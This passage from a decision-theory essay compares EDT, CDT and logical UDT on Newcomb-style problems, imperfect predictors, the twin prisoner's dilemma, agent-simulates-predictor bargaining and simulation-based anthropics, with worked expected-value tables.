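two-boxing is worth (1 − q)tM + K.

The terms with t are the same for both choices, so the agent takes one box when qM > K. With the usual stakes, q only has to exceed 0.001. If the predictor reproduces the reasoning with accuracy R, the condition becomes q(2R − 1)M > K. An EDT agent also counts the evidence from traits. If the trait-reading part has a gap of 0.54, as Neal's does, the EDT agent takes one box when [q + 0.54(1 − q)]M > K.

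The difference between the theories is easier to see if the clear box holds $500,000. The table shows how much more one-boxing is worth than two-boxing.

| Share q that reproduces the reasoning | EDT | Logical UDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$40,000 | −$500,000 |
| 0.25 | +$155,000 | −$250,000 |
| 0.5 | +$270,000 | $0 |
| 0.75 | +$385,000 | +$250,000 |
| 1 | +$500,000 | +$500,000 |

The EDT agent takes one box throughout, while the UDT agent switches when q passes one half. The UDT agent's valuation changes gradually, by $10,000 for each percentage point in q, and the two acts are worth the same at the switch. The switch is no more implausible than a shopper's decision to stop buying something when its price rises by a penny.

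The same calculation applies when q is the agent's degree of belief that it faces a simulating predictor. With $1,000 in the clear box and $1,000,000 at stake in the opaque one, a UDT agent takes both boxes only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the predictor isn't reproducing its reasoning. MacAskill's claim that FDT recommends two boxes in most Newcomb problems therefore holds only for agents who know a good deal about how their predictors work. With a larger sum in the clear box, ordinary uncertainty can lead EDT and UDT to recommend different choices.

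Demski's example of partial dependence concerns other people's choices. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is why the agent takes both boxes. If the agent's reasoning had led it to take one box, those 10% might have taken one box too. A predictor that forecasts whatever most Scots do would change its forecast only if they were nearly evenly divided, and Demski allows that a 10% change may not be enough. But if the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, the same 10% raises the chance of a full box by 0.1, which is worth $100,000 in expectation.

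Neal's predictors also learn from people who have reasoned about the problem, so their forecasts may depend partly on reasoning that the agent shares. Suppose that 80% of people take one box in the impersonal problem. If everyone who thinks as the agent does took both boxes instead, the majority would change only if this group made up more than 30% of the population. A UDT agent that believed this many people shared its decision procedure could have a reason to take one box, even if the predictor had never examined the agent itself.

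None of this fully answers MacAskill's series. The mixed predictor sometimes reproduces the agent's reasoning and sometimes doesn't, but each process in the series is a single mechanism that the agent may understand completely. For the advice to change gradually, some processes would have to depend partly on the agent's decision procedure. If dependence is all or nothing, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to +$999,000 between two nearly identical cases. Ordinarily, when the advice switches from one act to the other, the two acts are worth nearly the same on either side of the switch.

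MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two processes are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators perform different calculations if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same calculation in different notation if the foreign sign has the opposite meaning. Demski accepts that this is a big challenge for FDT, but suggests that an agent's judgements about how processes depend on each other could be subjective, as its probabilities already are.

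Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even FDT's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, so an agent partway along MacAskill's series has to judge the value of q. At the usual stakes a rough value is enough, since anything above 0.001 favours one box, but with $500,000 in the clear box the agent's choice may depend entirely on that judgement.

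## Predictors that reason like the agent, or less well

A driver who is unsure whether a hitchhiker will pay may ask herself what she would do in the hitchhiker's place and use the answer as her forecast. She has no statistics about people with the hitchhiker's traits and can't reproduce the hitchhiker's thoughts, so she relies on her own reasoning, which resembles the hitchhiker's in some ways and differs from it in others.

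Drivers who predict like this can be right fairly often without giving anybody a reason to pay. Suppose that 80% of people would pay, and that people's choices are independent. The four drivers in five who would pay trust everybody, and the fifth trusts nobody. The drivers are right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But payers and refusers both get a lift 80% of the time, so the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is zero. A gap appears only if two people facing the same problem agree more than 68% of the time.

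### How often the choices must match

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. A player receives more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so a CDT agent defects.

Let m be the chance that the two choices match, and suppose that it is the same whichever choice the agent makes. Then

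cooperating is worth 3m, and

defecting is worth 1 × m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m.

Cooperating is the better policy when 3m > 5 − 4m, so m must exceed 5/7, or about 0.714.

| Chance of matching | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the other player's chance of cooperating is h when the agent cooperates and f when it defects, the condition for cooperating becomes 3h > 1 + 4f. When f is one half or more, no value of h satisfies this, so the agent has no reason to cooperate even if h is 1.

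The players observe nothing relevant before choosing, so an EDT agent and a policy-level EDT agent use the same figures. A logical UDT agent also needs to know why the choices match. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an opponent who does exactly what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which put the threshold at 0.75. This opponent's move refers directly to the output of the agent's algorithm, so UDT ought to recommend cooperating. The paper then considers algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and agents who rely on an imperfect model of it. It gives no general account of how supposing a different output from one algorithm should affect algorithms related to it in these ways. The driver who consults her own judgement is one of these unsolved cases.

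### When both players only approximate the theory

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, has an FDT agent cooperate with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm. A LessWrong post, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, objects that nobody has explained why a close approximation would be enough for cooperation.

1. Two agents that both follow logical UDT perfectly will cooperate, because a single output settles both choices.
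2. Real agents can't follow the theory perfectly. They estimate expected utilities from samples, use rules of thumb for plans that are too hard to work out, and cut other corners, and two agents are unlikely to cut the same ones.
3. Two approximations that differ at all are different algorithms. The post treats a decision procedure as an enormous table that lists an act for every situation, so a difference in one row makes a different table.
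4. Both approximations depend on the ideal theory, but neither depends on the other. An agent that imagines a different output from its own approximation must therefore leave the other player's output as it was.
5. With the other player's choice held fixed, defecting brings more, so the logical UDT agent defects.
6. Conditional probability still registers the similarity. Both outputs stem from the same ideal theory, so one agent's cooperating is evidence that the other will cooperate. If they are similar enough, policy-level EDT agents cooperate.

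The post compares this with a trick for making CDT cooperate. One could claim that a perfect physical copy of a CDT agent is that agent, so its choice moves both bodies. Painting one copy's room a slightly different colour would break the identity and end the cooperation. On this view, logical UDT uses a broader notion of identity than CDT does, but still requires identity.

Step 4 carries much of the argument, and the post admits to having no great argument that approximations depend on the ideal theory in this way. It suggests picturing an approximation as the ideal theory's recommendation with some random noise added. This picture makes it possible to calculate how good the approximations must be. Suppose that each agent does what the ideal theory recommends with probability a, that their errors are independent, and that neither knows in advance which recommendation that is and thinks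 the two equally likely. The choices match when both agents follow the recommendation or both depart from it, so

m = a² + (1 − a)².

The value of m exceeds 5/7 when a, the probability that each agent follows the theory, is above about 0.83. If a is 0.9, m is 0.82, and a policy-level EDT agent values cooperating at 2.46 and defecting at 1.72.

The calculation also shows a weakness in step 6. Suppose the agent has worked out that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. Because the errors are independent, it then expects the other player to cooperate 90% of the time whatever it does, so cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6. Knowing the recommendation screens off the agent's own choice, as knowing one's category did with the trait-based predictor. The post states that its conclusion holds only without screening off, but an agent trying to follow a theory will naturally try to find out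 what the theory recommends. To keep cooperating, it would have to choose its policy based on the beliefs it held before it found out.

Similar agents also need some competence to cooperate. According to the post, two agents with very little computing power might fail to account for the correlation between them and defect.

### Attempts to rescue logical cooperation

A logical UDT agent could reason that the other player might, after all, be running exactly the same procedure. The post replies that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, so the chance of this is too small. How small is too small depends on the payoffs. Let s be the chance that the procedures are identical, and let c be the chance that the other player cooperates if they are not. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better when

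s > (1 + c) / (3 + c),

which lies between one third and one half. That is a lot to ask of two independently built agents. But suppose that mutual cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to each player and defecting brings an extra $1,000. Then s only has to exceed 0.001, and the post's reply is much less convincing.

Agents that approximate the ideal theory in hard cases might still follow it exactly in easy ones, such as the standard prisoner's dilemma. According to the post, the two agents would then need to draw the line between easy and hard cases in exactly the same place, or their tables for the easy cases would differ. They might avoid this by treating every situation separately, but situations can vary continuously, and real ones are too messy for agents to describe completely.

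This answer seems too strict. Two calculators can agree on a sum even if one makes mistakes with square roots. Similarly, two people may have different memories and tastes, and be unable to guess what the other would draw on a blank page, yet share the few steps of reasoning that settle a prisoner's dilemma. A commenter makes a related complaint that the post takes the supposed rules for logical graphs too seriously. The commenter sees these graphs as practical models that an agent builds to work out what follows from its decisions, and says different agents may reasonably build different ones. These objections weaken step 3, but they leave open when two pieces of messy human reasoning count as the same calculation, a problem Soares and Fallenstein had left unsolved.

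The post also considers the reply that there may be natural ways to approximate a theory on which agents tend to converge. That would make the agents more correlated, which would help policy-level EDT agents, but logical UDT agents would still need to converge exactly. An agent with more computing power would also have to waste some of it to match a weaker one.

Agents may instead start with a few simple principles from their developers and move towards the ideal theory as they learn. According to the post, two such agents might be so weakly correlated that they would defect even if they used policy-level EDT. Even so, in its view, logical UDT has no advantage here, because procedures with different origins are even less likely to depend on one another.

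The last, more ingenious reply is that an agent could act as if it were choosing the ideal theory's output, because it knows that its own approximation tracks that theory. The other player's approximation also depends on that output. The post argues that two agents who reason this way both end up defecting. Each imagines itself as the ideal agent, facing someone who also pretends to be the ideal agent and will therefore cooperate, so each sees nothing to lose by defecting. The post expresses uncertainty about whether this way of reasoning is coherent.

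In real dilemmas, the players' payoffs are seldom exactly alike, which is a complication for both theories. Ideal agents could deal with this by choosing a policy that covers both positions, such as "cooperate if I am player 1, and cooperate if I am player 2". According to the post, agents that only approximate either theory will probably find this harder.

### What this means for the hitchhiker

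The post briefly applies its argument to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works out what an approximation of UDT would do in general, her forecast and the agent's choice resemble the two players' choices, and a logical UDT agent might take both boxes. If she builds a rough model of this particular agent, her forecast depends on the agent's own procedure, and there is a good case for taking only one.

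The same distinction applies to drivers. Suppose one driver predicts what a passenger will do by asking what she would do herself, while another models the passenger. Both have the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate, and the gap between the two rates is large enough to justify paying. A policy-level EDT agent pays either driver. On the post's assumptions, a logical UDT agent pays only the driver who modelled it. Most people who try to read a stranger presumably do some of both, so the mixed-predictor calculation applies to them. At the usual stakes, even a small contribution from modelling the passenger is enough for the logical UDT agent to pay.

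The post assumes that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, and argues that anyone who agrees has a reason to prefer policy-level EDT to logical UDT. It doesn't claim that policy-level EDT is correct by some neutral measure, since each theory maximizes expected utility as calculated under that theory. It also mentions Troll Bridge, a logical version of the smoking lesion in which people usually think logical UDT gives the right answer.

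Anyone persuaded by the argument also has to accept the rest of policy-level EDT. Conditional probability reflects shared schooling and shared lesions as well as similar reasoning, so an agent that cooperates with a similar reasoner on this basis also leaves $1,000 in the box because people who do so tend to have a certain gene. A theory that counted only the similarity of reasoning would avoid this, but it would need an account of partial logical dependence, which nobody has.

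### As the copies become less exact

Much of the intuitive appeal of cooperating comes from the case of exact copies. Two copies of a deterministic computer program with identical inputs make the same choices, even if they are far apart. If one decides on a whim to draw a cat, the other draws the same cat. Neither can make their choices differ, so one cannot defect while the other cooperates. Defecting on such a copy therefore looks like a mistake about which outcomes are possible.

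Newcomb's problem can produce the same feeling if the agent practises with play money before facing the real boxes, an idea that goes back to Gary Drescher. The agent takes only the opaque box and finds it full, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, and tries changing its mind at the last moment. After enough rounds, it feels as if it decides what the opaque box will contain.

This sense of control depends on the predictor being right even when the person chooses by a silly method. Somebody playing for fun might take one box if the next sentence they think of has an odd number of letters. A predictor would need an extremely detailed model of that person to foresee the choice. Two people with slightly different minds would soon stop making the same choices if they chose this way, and each would lose the sense of controlling the other's choice.

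The intuitive appeal of one-boxing therefore weakens faster than the argument for it. The argument depends on how often the choices match when the stakes are real and both parties are trying to choose well. Two similar people might agree no more often than chance when playing for fun, but 90% of the time when the money is real. In that case, 0.9 is the figure to compare with 5/7. Small differences between two copies, such as the color of their hats, may hardly affect this figure. Other differences may matter more. For example, if one copy learns that the other has already chosen, it may start to think that cooperating is now pointless, which the other copy never thought.

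An inexact predictor also makes it easier to sympathize with two-boxing. Many people would find it hard to give up $1,000 because of a forecast by a long-dead relative who was 80% accurate, but one-boxing is still worth about four times as much as two-boxing by the evidential calculation. Intuition seems to depend on whether the agent feels in control, while the calculation depends on how much more likely the million is given one-boxing than given two-boxing. A weaker feeling of control therefore isn't by itself a reason to think the calculation fails, though it may be a reason to examine what the calculation relies on.

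### Other people as evidence

Neal thinks the causal answer is correct in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In his example, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each authorized a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can secretly redirect her payment, so that she receives $1,000 and the other loses the million. They care only about money, will never meet again, and have no reputation to protect.

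In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that each player in such a dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, with the other player serving as a rough simulation of her. EDT recommends that Alice cooperate when the average of R₁ and R₂ exceeds 0.5005, where R₁ is the chance that Sue cooperates given that Alice does, and R₂ is the chance that Sue defects given that Alice does. The threshold is the same as in Newcomb's problem because the stakes are the same.

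Someone might object, as in the tickle defence, that Alice already knows her inclinations, so her choice gives her no further evidence about Sue. Ahmed answers that Alice and Sue may share a way of deliberating that involves chance. Alice could then know all her desires, and which way she is leaning halfway through, without knowing what she will choose until she decides, so her decision would still be evidence of Sue's.

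Neal accepts that EDT and CDT conflict here, but he sides with CDT. Sue may be a fairly good simulation of Alice, but she is an equally good simulation of Mary, another embezzler of the same kind. Since nobody has predicted Alice in particular, he thinks the dilemma resembles his impersonal Newcomb problem, in which one forecast applies to the whole population. Alice doesn't know what share of people like her would cooperate. If she cooperates, she should raise her estimate of that share, and therefore of the chance that Sue cooperates.

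He calculates how strong this evidence is. Suppose Alice's knowledge amounts to having seen 2a earlier embezzlers in the same position, half of whom cooperated. After she makes her own choice, the chance that Sue's matches it is

m = 1/2 + 1/(4a + 2).

At Neal's stakes, EDT recommends cooperating as long as she has seen fewer than about 1,000 cases. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, an EDT agent defects even if a is 1, which makes every possible share of cooperators equally likely beforehand. In that case m is only two-thirds, and cooperating requires more than 5/7. The agent's own choice is a single observation, which isn't enough to justify cooperating at these payoffs without further reason to think the other player is unusually similar.

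Neal also points out that if embezzlers from one population meet at random, the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average, like the one-boxers in the impersonal problem. Cooperators can do better overall only if there are several groups with different habits and people meet others from their own group. Even then, he says, Alice has no control over which group she belongs to. He suspects that people's discomfort with defecting is a moral reaction to characters who care only about money.

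Neal's argument is persuasive when Alice and Sue are linked only by belonging to the same population, but it doesn't show that a logical UDT agent would defect. If a share w of the embezzlers decide by the same procedure as Alice, then Sue is one of them with probability w, and at Neal's stakes w only has to exceed 0.001 for a logical UDT agent to cooperate. This possibility makes no difference under CDT, because Alice's choice still has no effect on Sue.

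Voting has the same structure with many more players. Neal describes a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote "yes". A supporter's vote has almost no chance of deciding the result, but it is evidence about what other supporters will do. EDT can therefore recommend voting, whereas CDT recommends staying home if voting is any trouble. This disagreement arises only for selfish voters. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan showed in 2007 that there is no puzzle about voters who care about others, because the chance of deciding an election falls as the electorate grows, but the number of people who benefit rises in proportion.

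Neal then changes the example so that voting is evidence of higher turnout for the opposing candidate. Tolerant people tend to support the liberal candidate, and conscientious people the conservative. One voter has both traits and supports the liberal. She thinks that conscientious people decide whether to vote much as she does, while others decide on impulse. EDT advises her not to vote, because her voting would be evidence that conscientious people are voting, and most of them support the conservative.

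The reasoning does look bizarre, and it suggests that people who like EDT's advice about voting may like it because it happens to agree with their sense of civic duty. Logical UDT may have the same problem. If supporters of both candidates use the same calculation to decide whether to vote, then supposing a different result changes the conservative turnout too. The UDT agent avoids this only if the calculation depends on which candidate a person supports.

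### When the agent can work out the prediction

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues for cooperation from symmetry. Two equally rational players who know that they are equally rational can rule out the case in which one cooperates and the other defects. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. According to the post, the result could depend on how much computing power each player has, because the symmetry breaks if one of them can work out what the other will do.

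In a version of Newcomb's problem that LessWrong writers call "agent simulates predictor", the predictor is much less capable than the agent. She can't simulate the agent, but she can reason about it in general terms and usually reaches the right conclusion. The agent has enough computing power to reproduce her reasoning in full.

The agent begins by working out the predictor's forecast. It then knows what the opaque box contains, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, because she knows that the agent will work out her forecast and treat it as settled. She therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to do the calculation would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

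An agent that works out the predictor's forecast by reasoning has, in effect, seen inside the opaque box. An EDT agent that can foresee this would prefer not to learn the forecast, but avoiding a line of reasoning is harder than not looking in the box, since the agent may derive the forecast in the ordinary course of deliberation. Ignoring observations also doesn't help if the agent still updates its beliefs on the results of its calculations. A policy-level agent whose prior already contains every mathematical fact knows the forecast before it compares any policies, so its choice of policy can't influence the forecast.

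A weak predictor can still be reliable about an agent that knows her forecast, as long as the agent wants money. She can easily predict that it will take both boxes whatever she forecasts. She would always be wrong about an agent that did the opposite of her forecast out of spite, but she doesn't need to be reliable about agents like that.

The problem is particularly clear for agents that choose by searching for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst until it can prove that some policy would lead to one, and then adopts that policy. If the predictor also uses proofs but is weaker, such an agent can calculate that the box is empty and so prove that taking one box yields nothing. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* finds it worrying that the agent proves this and fails to prove that taking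 one box yields $1,000,000. The agent's formal system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so the agent can't rely on the predictor's proofs about it being correct. The commenter allows that two-boxing might be correct for an agent in this position.

If the agent's calculation is fallible, the EDT agent may still take one box. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent's attempt to work out the predictor's forecast is right 99% of the time. If the attempt suggests that the box is full, the chance that it is full is 0.999 given one-boxing and 0.917 given two-boxing. The difference of 0.082 is far more than the 0.001 needed to favor one-boxing when the prizes are a million dollars and a thousand. With these prizes, the EDT agent switches to two boxes only when its attempts go wrong less than about once in 9,000 times, because its choice remains strong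 enough evidence about the box until it is nearly certain of the forecast. So a person who only has a good idea of what a predictor expects isn't yet in the position of the agent in the story.

The same difficulty arises when the driver predicts the hitchhiker's choice by asking what she would do in his place. A hitchhiker who knows her well may know what she would do. Once he is sure of that, any similarity between them no longer gives him a reason to pay.

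### The player who names nine

Predicting well can also be a handicap in bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game from a 2011 post by Slepnev in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, and the human knows that the agent predicts well.

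The agent's best reply to any number is whatever is left of the 10.

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human receives | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 8 | 2 | $8 | $2 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Nothing it writes earns money | $10 or $0 | $0 |

The human reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and settle for 1, so he writes 9. He doesn't write 10 because the agent would then have no reason to let him have it. The agent does foresee the 9 and writes 1. The human can't simulate the agent and has only heard that it is a powerful predictor, yet he wins nine times as much money as the agent. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent.

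*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the range to 0–3. The human then writes 2 and the agent writes 1. Commenters object that this isn't really a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always better in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas here a player who is sure that the other will write 2 does best by writing 1. The game is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can beat a perfect predictor at Chicken by resolving not to swerve, because the predictor foresees this and has to swerve.

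Writing the higher number can be better for the human even if the agent sometimes fails to foresee it and give way. In the smaller game, the human is sure to get $1 by writing 1, as long as the agent never writes 3. Writing 2 gets the human $2 if the agent foresees it and gives way, so it is better if the chance of this is more than one half. In the original game, if writing 5 would guarantee the human $5, writing 9 is better when the agent gives way more than five times in nine.

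Commenters disagree about whether the agent has lost anything. One points out that it is still a dollar better off than before the game. Another asks why it doesn't turn itself into an agent that always writes 9. Whether committing to a fixed number would help depends on how the human responds. Suppose the agent writes 5 whatever it foresees, and let d be the chance that the human recognizes this policy and also writes 5. Otherwise he writes 9 and both get nothing. The policy is worth 5d dollars on average, compared with $1 for always giving the best reply, so it is better when d exceeds 0.2. Always writing 9 is better still if enough people will settle for 1, but two players who both do it get nothing.

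The human in the story has only a vague idea of how UDT works, so d may be close to zero. If it is, writing 1 is the agent's best policy, and the theory's apparent defect may simply reflect the agent's bargaining position. The human has left the agent only one good option, and the agent can't do the same to someone who can't predict it.

### How early to choose

An agent can deal with a weaker predictor by choosing its policy before working out her forecast. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposes doing this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs about mathematics improve the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly, uses its early beliefs to choose a policy, and follows that policy whatever it later works out.

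In the problem with the weaker predictor, the early inductor hasn't yet calculated the predictor's forecast. It may already have learned that such predictors are usually right, so it can expect the box to be full if its policy is to one-box. It chooses that policy, and the predictor can foresee the choice. By the time the agent can calculate the forecast, the result does not change what it does.

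An agent that chooses its policy early can still benefit from its later thinking, because a policy can take the results of calculations as inputs. For example, before doing any calculations, the agent can recognize that "If my calculations show that the bridge is unsafe, take the other road" is a good policy. Choosing early does harm only when the agent is wrong at that point about which policies are good.

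A logical inductor's first beliefs are close to arbitrary, so an agent that commits itself at that stage might do so because of a belief that a little more thought would have corrected. In the number-naming game, it might adopt the policy of always writing 9 before it has noticed that other players could do the same. If it waits too long, it already knows the forecast and faces the original problem again. Demski asks whether there is a principled way to avoid the chaos of the early beliefs without learning what the agent ought to ignore. He thinks his proposal handles the weaker predictor without getting game theory badly wrong, but he also calls it "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight.

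The agent needs to know the payoffs and how reliable the predictor is, but it must not yet have used her forecast. This is difficult because both kinds of knowledge come from the same sort of thinking, and the agent can't tell in advance which calculations will spoil its choice. The right moment to stop thinking also depends on the predictor. The simpler her method, the sooner the agent will work out her forecast, so a stopping point that is early enough for a sophisticated predictor may be too late for a crude one. Using a still earlier set of beliefs to choose the moment doesn't solve the problem, since the agent then has to decide how long to think before making that choice.

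## When the agent may be the predictor's simulation

An agent that updates on everything it sees can sometimes still make the updateless choice if it has reason to doubt what it sees. Suppose a predictor forecasts the agent's choice by simulating the agent in enough detail to reproduce its thoughts and experiences. The simulated agent seems to be standing in front of two boxes, deciding what to take, and the real agent has the same experience a little later. An agent having this experience can't tell whether it is the simulated agent or the real one. If it is the simulated agent, its choice determines what the predictor puts in the real box.

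Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what this means for a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs one exact simulation, and the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the simulated agent or the real one. If it is the simulated agent, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

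½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

The CDT agent takes one box, although it counts only the causal effects of its act.

A policy of one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than a policy of two-boxing, which is twice the $499,500 that a CDT agent expects to gain by taking one box. Neal explains the difference by pointing out that two agents make the choice, and each expects that gain. A logical UDT agent attributes both effects to a single choice, because the same output determines both the prediction and the act. The CDT agent thinks its choice affects only one of them.

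Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson both published versions of this argument about twenty years ago. David Lewis came close to it in 1979. He wrote that the best way to predict somebody's choice would be to make a replica of them and put it in the same predicament, but he didn't ask how the person could know they weren't the replica.

### A full box that may not be real

In the transparent Newcomb problem, EDT and CDT agents that see two full boxes take both, because they are sure of the contents. Demski suggests in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that an agent shouldn't be sure of the real boxes' contents if it may be in Omega's simulation. Omega shows the simulated agent two full boxes to find out how it would respond, whatever Omega later puts in the real ones.

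Suppose Omega's simulation is perfect and a CDT agent expects to take one box. Both the simulated agent and the real one then see two full boxes, so the agent assigns a probability of one half to being the simulation. If it is the simulated agent, taking one box gets the real agent $1,000,000, and taking both leaves the real agent with $1,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected payoff of one-boxing is therefore higher by ½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000.

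A CDT agent that expects to take both boxes has an even stronger reason to change its mind. If it takes both, the real agent never sees a full second box, so an agent that sees one must be in the simulation. If it takes only one box there, the real agent gets $1,000,000. The agent's doubt about whether it is real also solves the problem of acts with probability zero, since a simulated agent can see two full boxes and take both.

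An EDT agent that is certain it is not the simulation takes both boxes at every error rate above zero. Suppose instead that the agent may be the simulation, and that Omega always runs the simulation but misreads the result with probability ε. A simulated agent then sees two full boxes in every possible case, so the EDT agent can't rule out any case when it sees them. If it therefore keeps its prior probabilities, it values the two acts as the policy-level agent values the two policies, and it takes one box when the error rate is 1%.

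Counterfactual mugging works in a similar way. Omega can find out whether the agent would pay after tails by simulating an agent that sees tails. Suppose it does this only when the real coin has landed heads. An agent that updates on seeing tails then can't conclude that the real coin landed tails, because it is equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the simulated agent after heads. Paying loses $100 in the first case and earns the real agent $10,000 in the second, so a CDT agent values paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. This equals the value of the policy, because exactly one agent sees tails however the coin lands.

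An agent may find it harder to doubt its own calculations. Demski notes that a logical inductor knows whatever its traders calculate. It has no natural way to consider that it might be in a simulation where Omega has tampered with the calculation. So it isn't clear how this kind of doubt would help an agent that has calculated a weaker predictor's forecast.

### What the argument assumes

The simulated agent must have the same experiences as the real one. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of how it works, not what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. If the simulation had no experiences, an agent that had any would know it was real. Neal would then treat the simulation like a forecast from categories and take both boxes.

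The simulated surroundings must also match the real ones. Neal's predictor must know what is in the room where the participant deliberates, and the room must be isolated from the outside world. A participant who looked out of a window and saw something the predictor couldn't have foreseen would have evidence of being real rather than simulated.

The simulated agent must also care what the real agent receives. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice, so the simulated agent will never spend the money. If it cares only about itself, it should choose as though it were the real agent, because its choice makes no difference to it if it is simulated. CDT then recommends two boxes again. Neal finds this indifference bizarre in somebody who has nearly the same thoughts as the real agent and can never be sure they aren't that agent. He also doubts that it is coherent.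 People change from minute to minute, so a concern for "me" narrow enough to exclude the real agent might also exclude one's own future self.

That last argument is open to dispute, because the real participant doesn't grow out of the simulated one the way a person's future self grows out of their present self. But the simulated agent needs to care only a little about the real one for one-boxing to be better. If it values a dollar for the real agent at w dollars for itself, one-boxing is better when w exceeds 0.001. If the clear box held $500,000, w would have to exceed 0.5.

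Finally, the predictor must actually use a simulation. An agent that isn't sure it does can use its overall probability, s, of being in a simulation. A CDT agent takes one box when sM > (1 − s)K, so at the usual stakes s must exceed about 0.001. Neal sets aside the related worry that an agent facing such a powerful predictor might suspect there is no real participant and no money. This suspicion lowers the stakes but doesn't change which choice is better, because neither choice earns anything if there is nobody to pay.

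### A predictor that sometimes guesses

When the predictor makes mistakes, the agent may find it harder to say how likely it is to be the simulated one. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is 75% accurate. It flips a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability one half. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. The policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and the policy of two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

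One agent faces the boxes after heads and two do after tails, which matches the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory in between so that she can't tell one waking from another. Philosophers disagree about how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. Some say one half (halving), because she was certain to wake either way and has learned nothing. Others say one third (thirding), because only a third of wakings would follow heads if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times.

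| The agent is | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Real, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |

A CDT agent that uses thirding values one-boxing at

⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

more than two-boxing. On average, 1.5 agents face this choice, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, the advantage of the one-boxing policy. With halving, the CDT agent's figure is $249,250 per instance, which makes only about $374,000 in total. Thirding suits CDT because it makes each possibility count in proportion to the number of agents in it, and CDT credits each agent only with what that agent causes.

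An EDT agent also treats its choice as evidence of what the other agent does, so it counts the whole result when evaluating that choice. If it uses halving, it gives heads and tails equal weight. After heads, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. After tails, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The averages are $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing, the same as the expected values of the corresponding policies.

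If the EDT agent uses thirding, it gives tails a weight of two-thirds, and the figures become about $833,333 and $167,667, a difference of $665,667 instead of $499,000. The agent has counted the simulation twice, once because there are two agents after tails and again because each takes credit for what both do.

All four combinations favour one box here, but they can disagree when the predictor simulates less often. Suppose it runs a simulation with probability q and otherwise fills the box at random. The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is then q, so one-boxing is the better policy when qM > K. The table shows how large q must be for each kind of agent to take one box.

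| | $1,000 in the clear box | $500,000 in the clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Better policy | 0.001 | 1/2 |
| CDT with thirding | 0.001 | 1/2 |
| CDT with halving | about 0.002 | 2/3 |
| EDT with halving | 0.001 | 1/2 |
| EDT with thirding | about 0.0005 | 1/3 |

An EDT agent that uses thirding therefore takes one box when q is between about 0.0005 and 0.001, even though two-boxing is the better policy. If q is 0.00075, for example, it values one-boxing at about $500 more than two-boxing, but the policy of one-boxing is worth $250 less. The range of q where it chooses wrongly widens as the amount in the clear box increases.

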